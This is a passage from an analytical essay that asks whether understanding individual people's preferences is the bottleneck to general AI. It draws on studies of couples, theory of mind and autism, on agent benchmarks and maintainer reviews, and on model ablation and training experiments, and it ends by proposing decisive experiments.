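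Couples also make many mistakes about each other's everyday tastes. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2011) asked 38 younger couples and 20 older ones to predict how much their partners would like 118 items, including dishes, films and kitchen designs. The older couples, who had been together for about 40 years on average, were more confident but less accurate than the younger ones, who had been together for about two. The older couples may have paid less attention to recent changes in their partners' tastes, or relied too much on existing beliefs. More exposure to a person doesn't guarantee better predictions, just as 500 survey answers didn't make digital twins much more accurate.

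Adults also tend to start from their own tastes. Harry Davis and colleagues (1986) found that husbands and wives predicted each other's preferences for new products largely from their own. This resembles the 14-month-olds' mistake, except that adults know their guess could be wrong. The strategy is often sensible, because couples tend to have similar tastes and a person's own reaction is some evidence of what others will like.

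These studies measure how well people predict one another's preferences without being able to ask, which leaves out much of what people do well. Someone choosing a kitchen with her husband can show him three designs, watch his face and drop the one he hates, instead of guessing his opinion of 40.

### Mind-reading and general intelligence

If understanding people were central to general intelligence, more intelligent people should tend to be better at it. Baker and colleagues (2014) pooled 77 results from about 3,600 people who had taken both an intelligence test and Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The average correlation was 0.24, so scores on one test accounted for about 6% of the variance in the other.

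Measurement error probably lowers this figure. If the reliability of the eyes test were 0.6 and that of the intelligence test 0.9, the underlying correlation would be about 0.33, or 11% of the variance. Im-Bolter et al. (2016) cite a meta-analysis in which understanding false beliefs shared 15% of its variance with executive function, the skills used for planning and controlling impulses. That fell to 8% after accounting for verbal ability. These modest links suggest that social understanding is partly separate from other abilities, as premise 5 requires. However, Dowker, Frye and Tsuji (2023), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities*, report that researchers still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single thing, and whether it is a specific function or depends on abilities such as language.

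Neither of these tests measures preference understanding. Someone can recognise worry in a pair of eyes without knowing whether that person wants advice or company. The correlations also come from people who nearly all know that tastes differ, so they can't show how never grasping this would affect someone's intelligence. Similarly, a weak link between height and scoring among professional basketball players wouldn't show that height is irrelevant to basketball.

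### What research on autism can and can't show

In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a doll called Sally, who put a marble in a basket and left. A second doll, Anne, then moved the marble to a box. Asked where Sally would look for it, 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to the box, while most of the other children correctly pointed to the basket. Many psychologists concluded that autistic people have a weaker theory of mind. Since many autistic people are highly intelligent, some took this as evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on understanding other minds.

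Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau (2019) dispute that autistic people have a theory-of-mind deficit. They argue that many autistic people pass theory-of-mind tests, many people who aren't autistic fail them, and important early findings haven't replicated. Different tests also often give inconsistent results, as Poulin-Dubois and Yott found with infants, so it is unclear what a low score means.

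The task with Sally's marble also tests belief, not preference. Candida Peterson and colleagues (2005) gave autistic children a series of tasks on understanding other people, and the easiest was recognising that two people can want different things. Even tests of desire can measure other skills. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes a task in which a child hears that a boy in a story prefers, say, a sandwich to candy, and predicts which one he will choose. To score a point, the child must also correctly answer questions that check memory and comprehension, so a child who understands that tastes differ could lose the point by forgetting what the boy liked.

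Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, proposed in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. He calls this the *double empathy problem*. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues (2016) found some support for it. Non-autistic people who watched videos of people's reactions were worse at working out what had just happened to an autistic person than to a non-autistic one.

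Evidence for Milton's proposal from conversation is mixed. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, and chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more of its details than chains of either group alone. A follow-up in 2025 with 311 participants found no such difference. The proposal may therefore hold for some kinds of understanding but not others.

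Autistic people therefore shouldn't be treated as a clear case of general intelligence without an understanding of other people's preferences. This doesn't support the causal claim either, because failing to find an exception isn't evidence that none could exist. But Milton's argument matters for testing machines. If people's accuracy in understanding each other depends on how similar they are, a system that learned mostly from one group's writing could seem perceptive to testers from that group and obtuse to everyone else.

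### What "human-level" can fairly require

Nearly every adult can set aside their own taste when someone has shown a different one, as the 18-month-olds appeared to do. A system that kept offering crackers to someone who had just refused them would fall short of human level, even if it accurately predicted what most people choose. But a human-level system wouldn't have to know what each person will choose, since spouses and close relatives often don't, or understand everyone equally well, since people don't do that either.

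For work, the standard should be higher and specific to the job. A kitchen designer knows which questions to ask, notices when a client's polite answer hides a doubt, and changes the plan after seeing how the client reacts to a drawing. A fair test would give a system and a designer the same clients, the same information and the same chance to ask questions, and compare how well the resulting kitchens suit the people who use them. When a person can't answer, as with an unconscious patient, the system would have to match the roughly 68% accuracy that relatives achieve, ideally without failing patients with unusual wishes.

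Tests without human scores, such as UserBench and JARVIS-Bench, can't show whether a model meets such a standard.

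## How to tell whether preference understanding is a bottleneck

An AI kitchen designer could do worse than a professional because it misjudges what its clients want, or because it draws cupboards that don't fit the wall. Developers who want to improve it need to know whether its understanding of clients or its spatial planning is the *bottleneck*, meaning the component whose improvement would raise overall performance most for a given effort.

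Preference understanding is necessary for AGI if AGI can't be achieved without it, and it is a bottleneck if it holds current systems back more than their other weaknesses do. It could be necessary without being the bottleneck today, just as a car needs wheels but better wheels won't help if the tank is empty. It could also be the bottleneck today without being necessary, if there were a slower way to get the same result, such as letting clients correct every draft.

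### A model with two components

Suppose a job succeeds only if the work is technically sound and also suits the client. Let C, technical competence, be the share of jobs on which the work is sound. Let F, preference fit, be the share of that sound work that suits the client. The success rate is then

S = C × F.

If competence (C) is 0.9 and fit (F) is 0.5, the system succeeds on 45% of jobs. Perfect competence would raise this to 50%, but raising fit to just 0.6 would raise it to 54%, so fit is the bottleneck. Competence is the bottleneck for a system with a competence of 0.4 and a fit of 0.9. It succeeds on 36% of jobs, and perfect fit would raise this only to 40%, while raising competence to 0.5 would raise it to 45%. Both systems need both components, because the success rate (S) is zero whenever C or F is zero.

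Whether fit is the bottleneck also depends on how much effort it takes to improve. For the system with high competence and low fit, raising fit by ten points adds 9 points of success, while raising competence by ten points adds 5. Fit therefore stops being the bottleneck if improving it by a point takes more than 1.8 times as much effort as improving competence by a point. It may well take less, given how little data Jiang and colleagues needed to train a small model to recognise preferences.

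With C and F defined this way, the formula always gives the right success rate. But changing one component while holding the other fixed assumes that the two can change separately. On the by-product view, better general ability also improves fit, as SimBench's results suggest. If raising competence from 0.9 to 1 also raised fit from 0.5 to 0.6, success would reach 60%, more than the 54% from improving fit alone.

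The calculation also assumes that every job depends on the client's tastes. Suppose only a fifth of jobs do, and success on the rest depends only on competence. The system with a competence of 0.9 and a fit of 0.5 then succeeds on 81% of all jobs. Raising either competence or fit to 1 would increase this to 90%, but raising competence by 0.1 would add 9 percentage points, while raising fit by 0.1 would add only 1.8. Which component is the bottleneck can therefore depend on the share of personal tasks, which is the subject of premise 2.

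Poor fit doesn't always mean poor understanding, either. A system may know what a client wants and fail to deliver it, or the client may have withheld something that no designer could have guessed. Researchers can test whether understanding is the problem by sorting failures by cause, supplying the missing information, or impairing or training the system's ability to understand preferences.

### Sorting failures by cause

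If fit with the client's preferences is the bottleneck, most rejected work should be technically sound, and another client would often have accepted it. If competence is the bottleneck, most of it should have flaws that no client would accept.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the written brief and the input files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which most evaluators conclude that the agent's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, achieved 2.5%.

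Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

The shares total more than 100% because some deliverables had several problems. None of the categories covers mismatches with a particular client's taste. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Differences in taste could account for some of the "poor quality" failures, but the examples in that category include child-like drawings made of simple shapes, which few clients would want. For the agents of 2025, competence was clearly the bottleneck on this test. Their few successes even included logos, advertisements and sound effects, where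 one might expect taste to matter most.

Scores then rose quickly. The best agent reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* credits the newest frontier models with the improvement. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed that model at 41.3% and no other model above 21.3%. Agents still learn nothing about the client beyond the brief and the files, so a sixteenfold rise in 13 months suggests that most of the early failures had technical causes. But Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half of the projects, and the categories from 2025 can't show why. As agents become more competent, misjudged tastes could account for more of the remaining failures.

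The index would probably not detect such a change, because its design excludes individual tastes. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to think as a reasonable client would and set aside their personal preferences. The professional who had done each job supplied the brief, and the researchers followed up when material was missing. They also excluded projects that involve interacting with the client, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions.

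The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable, but this doesn't show that taste hardly matters, because high agreement is expected when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could call it a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Their disagreement may come partly from differences in taste and partly from the difficulty of choosing between two bad pieces of work.

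Software allows a more revealing comparison, because a program can test whether code works, while a person decides whether to accept it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source software, with automated tests for the solutions. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, the best agents solved 79.2% of these problems by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026.

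METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Averaged over five models, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

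Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons. Some changes didn't solve the problem and others broke something else in the project, and both are failures of competence that the tests didn't detect. The third reason was poor code quality, such as bad style or disregard for the project's standards. Code quality does concern what maintainers want, but a project's standards apply to every contributor, and an agent can learn many of them by reading the existing code. Like TASTE, the study mostly measures whether models meet the shared standard of a small community. Models were also getting better at meeting it, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet's advantage over Claude 4 Opus was mainly in code quality.

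METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections may reflect individual taste, with a maintainer disagreeing with whoever made the original decision. But a project's standards can also change over the years, and the same maintainer may decide differently on different days. On average, the maintainers judged the human-written changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about small details.

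METR doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. An earlier METR study covered 18 much larger tasks, but METR's own staff reviewed the code, so its results are weaker evidence of what maintainers want.

An agent can also write working code and fail a test because it made a different choice from the original programmer. OpenAI notes that tests written to check one programmer's change can be too strict to accept every valid solution. Anyone who counts all failed tests as incompetence will overestimate how much of the problem is technical.

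### Supplying the missing information

Sorting failures by cause relies on someone's judgement of what went wrong. Researchers can avoid this by giving a system what it lacked and measuring how much it improves. If a full account of the client's preferences removes most failures, the lack of that knowledge was the main obstacle. If the system still fails, it either lacks competence or can't use what it has been told about the client.

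Ordinary coding benchmarks can't provide this comparison because, as *SLR-Eval* points out, they assume that the agent starts with a sound specification. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore made the specifications worse by having GPT-4o shorten the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, which removed details such as error messages and code samples. Six models then worked under three conditions: with the full description, with the shortened one, and with the shortened one plus a simulated user who knew the full description and would answer questions about it.

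Models that could ask questions solved up to 74% more problems than they did with the shortened description alone. A gain of that size would raise a 20% success rate to about 35%. With questions, Llama 3.1 reached 54% of the success rate it had with full descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89%, which was still significantly worse than with full descriptions.

The researchers had required the models to ask questions, because models seldom did so otherwise. In a separate experiment, a model received either a full or a shortened description and could decide whether to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 made the right decision 89% of the time when the instructions stressed that asking was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it, so it was right only half the time. Good questions also depended on doing some work first. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code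 before asking roughly four questions, and got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

The critics' reply to premise 4 is that a capable system can ask, and these results support that reply, as long as the system notices when it needs to. They are much weaker evidence about preferences, because the missing details were mostly facts about a fault. Two people who hit the same fault see the same error message, so a model can ask for it without knowing how people differ. The simulated user was also probably more cooperative than a real one, and it could reveal which files needed changing.

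Other experiments, such as UserBench and PrefDisco, do withhold users' preferences from the assistant. PrefDisco comes closer to the comparison needed here because it also tested assistants that had the user's full profile. But its users were invented, and it didn't separately measure how much technical help would have improved the answers.

Here too, a professional should receive the same vague instructions, because the system's weak results are evidence that it understands clients poorly only if she does better.

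### Damaging the ability

Neurologists learn what a part of the brain does by observing which abilities patients lose when it is injured. Researchers can similarly damage parts of a language model on purpose. If planning, coding or mathematics depends on understanding people, disabling that understanding should also make the model worse at those tasks. If the model gets worse only at social tasks, its other abilities can work without that understanding.

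Damaging a system's understanding of preferences tests whether that ability is necessary more directly than whether it is a bottleneck. Removing an engine's oil would ruin the engine, but adding more oil wouldn't necessarily make the car faster. Similarly, a large loss in performance after the damage wouldn't show that improving the ability further would help.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that most affected a model's answers to theory-of-mind questions. They left out those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the others they had found with average values. Altering around 0.001% of each model's parameters cut Llama 3 8B's average theory-of-mind score from 61.7 to 49.0, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 66.9 to 43.4. Altering random parameters had no such effect.

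The altered models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to the way these models encode the position of each word. A model that can't encode word positions properly will do badly on a story about Sam and a mislabelled bag of popcorn, and on many other tasks. Jamba, a model that encodes positions differently, had no comparable set of parameters, and its theory-of-mind score rose slightly after the alteration. In the other models, the alteration seems to have damaged a general ability that theory of mind needs, which would explain the lower scores even if general ability doesn't depend on understanding people. Wu and colleagues also reported results for the amount of damage that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score most, which makes the effect look larger than a typical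 alteration would.

Results in *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) suggest a somewhat more specific effect. The researchers compared the activity inside 20 models when they read stories about people's mental states and when they read control stories. One story might involve someone who doesn't know that her keys have moved, and its control an out-of-date printed bus timetable. The researchers then switched off up to 1% of a model's units, choosing those whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units that showed little difference.

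Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers imply, by more than the comparison did. Scores on tests of grammar and of simple inference between sentences showed no credible fall. This counts against the causal claim, since some language abilities seem to survive damage to social understanding. However, the contrast is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't show that pragmatics scores fell more than scores on those language tests. Models also got worse at keeping track of objects as a text moves them around, about as much as they did at theory of mind. The effect on other tasks, including reasoning by analogy, was less consistent.

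*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the loss in tracking objects. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane, so she still believes it is on Elm Avenue. In a matching story, a photograph of the truck goes out of date in the same way. In a third version, written as computer code, a copy of a list keeps its old contents after the original list changes.

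The researchers measured how much each of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, contributed to its answers. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the heads that separated outdated beliefs from current ones largely matched those that did the same for code (correlation 0.90) and photographs (0.76). The researchers also added the activity pattern that marks an outdated photograph while the model processed stories about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than the pattern from beliefs did, and the pattern from code had 75% as much effect.

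Qwen therefore appears to handle false beliefs partly with a general mechanism for detecting when a record no longer matches the world. Damaging this mechanism would probably also make the model worse at reading code, but that would not show that programming depends on understanding people. Other models may differ, although the processing of beliefs was divided between attention heads in a similar way in Gemma 2 27B.

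None of these experiments tested models on cases where two people want different things. Sahin and colleagues note that their results don't cover desires, and the mechanism they found may be irrelevant to desires. Alice's belief about the truck is out of date, but her liking for tacos isn't an outdated version of Bob's liking for noodles. Damaging a trained model also can't show what it needed during training. Similarly, someone who learned to read by sounding out words and later went deaf can still read, even though hearing helped them learn.

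### Training the ability

If poor understanding of individuals limits a model's general ability, training it on data about individuals should also improve its performance on unrelated tasks. If preference understanding is a separate skill, the model should improve only on tasks that involve people.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, report what looks like the first result, but their experiment is no evidence that understanding individuals improves reasoning. They trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users, and its average accuracy on four tests of reasoning in mathematics, science and general subjects rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users pointed out that a step in a mathematical solution seemed wrong. The researchers built 10,000 such conversations from solutions with known errors and didn't tie them to particular users,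 so the model learned from corrections that would have been the same whoever made them.

In their other experiments, Jin and colleagues did use individual preferences. They took real conversations with ChatGPT and had a model summarise each user's tastes from that user's history. In a sample of 5,000 users, about 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% seemed to want answers that a beginner could follow. A reward model then used each user's summary to score 64 possible replies to each request, and the researchers trained the Llama model to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest. They trained another copy of the model on the same requests, using a reward model that had no information about the user.

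The comparison between these two copies is the informative one:

| Test | Rewards based on the user | Rewards that ignore the user |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the user better than ChatGPT's original reply | 61.0% | 52.7% |
| Follows instructions better than ChatGPT's original reply | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 64.3% | 64.4% |

Knowing about the user helped the model most in suiting its answers to that user. It made almost no difference on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two standard tests of answers to general requests. Without a correction for answer length, the model with user-based rewards led on AlpacaEval by 83.4% to 73.3%, but AI judges tend to favour longer answers. These results fit the view that preference understanding is a separate skill. They don't settle the matter, because neither standard test is mainly about reasoning, the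 reasoning results cover only the model that learned from flagged errors, and an AI judge made most of the comparisons.

Jin and colleagues also found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This fits Barreto and colleagues' argument for collecting a few choices from many people. But Jin and colleagues measured the benefit on conversations with users, so their result doesn't show a gain in anything else.

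*UserRL* (2025) provides eight environments in which models practise with simulated users. Models trained in them became more effective with other simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real people. Even a social skill completely separate from other abilities would produce this transfer from one set of users to another.

Training a model on individuals' preferences may even weaken its general abilities. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists reconciling adaptation to users with general competence among the field's main challenges. Dong and colleagues found that reward models became worse at judging safety and reasoning after training on some artificial users. If preference understanding were the bottleneck for general ability, we would expect such training to improve these judgments.

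### Four decisive experiments

To distinguish failures of fit from design faults, researchers need clients who give the same brief but want different things. Xu and colleagues define personalization similarly, as the same task leading to different outcomes for different users. A study could use a hundred pairs of households, with the two in each pair having identical kitchens and written briefs but different tastes. Each household would receive one design from an AI system and one from a professional, both of whom could ask the household the same number of questions. Engineers would check each design for faults. Each household would also judge its partner's designs, without knowing whose they were. A sound design that its own household rejects but the partner household accepts is a failure of fit.

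The claim that preference understanding is the bottleneck would be weaker if most of the AI's rejected designs had technical faults or if both households disliked them. It would also be weaker if the AI's designs suited clients at least as often as the professional's did, since the AI would then understand clients as well as the job requires.

**Supplying information.** The same system could work under four conditions. In one it gets no help. In another, an expert repairs every technical fault, and in another it receives a complete account of the client's preferences. In the last it gets both kinds of help. The two-component model predicts these success rates, provided that the system makes full use of what it learns about the client:

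| | No help | Faults repaired | Preferences supplied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence 0.9, fit 0.5 | 45% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Competence 0.4, fit 0.9 | 36% | 90% | 40% | 100% |

If repairing faults helps much more than supplying preferences, preference understanding isn't the bottleneck, unless that understanding is far easier to improve. A professional should also do the same jobs with and without the account of the client's preferences. If the account helps her as much as it helps the system, the problem was the client's incomplete brief, not the system's understanding. If the system still falls well short of 100% with faults repaired and preferences supplied, it may be unable to use preferences even when it knows them.

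**Damaging the ability.** Researchers could look for the components that let a model predict opposite choices for two people who face the same options, disable them, and check that the model now predicts the same choice for both people. As a control, they would do the same with components that distinguish two computer programs that sort the same list in opposite orders. The control is needed because a mechanism that seems specific to people may be more general, as the work on outdated photographs and code suggests.

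They would then test the damaged models on mathematics, programming and planning problems that involve no one's wishes. If a model can no longer tell people's tastes apart but still solves those problems as well as before, those abilities don't depend on preference understanding. To find out whether a model needs preference understanding to learn those abilities in the first place, researchers would have to train new models from scratch. One would learn from histories of many people's choices, and another from the same histories with the choices shuffled between people, so that no person's choices show consistent tastes. If both became equally good at everything else, that would be strong evidence against the causal claim.

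An experiment could train the ability directly, using the same computing power to train each of three copies of one capable model further. The first copy would learn from comparisons of answers, each labelled with the person who made it. The second would get the same comparisons with the labels shuffled, so it could learn overall preferences but not what any individual likes. The third would train on mathematics and code. All three would then take tests of reasoning, planning and work for new clients.

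The claim would lose support if the copy with correct labels beat the copy with shuffled labels only at predicting people. Better reasoning as well would not be enough to show that preference understanding is the bottleneck. The copy with correct labels would also have to improve more across the whole range of tasks than the copy that studied mathematics and code.
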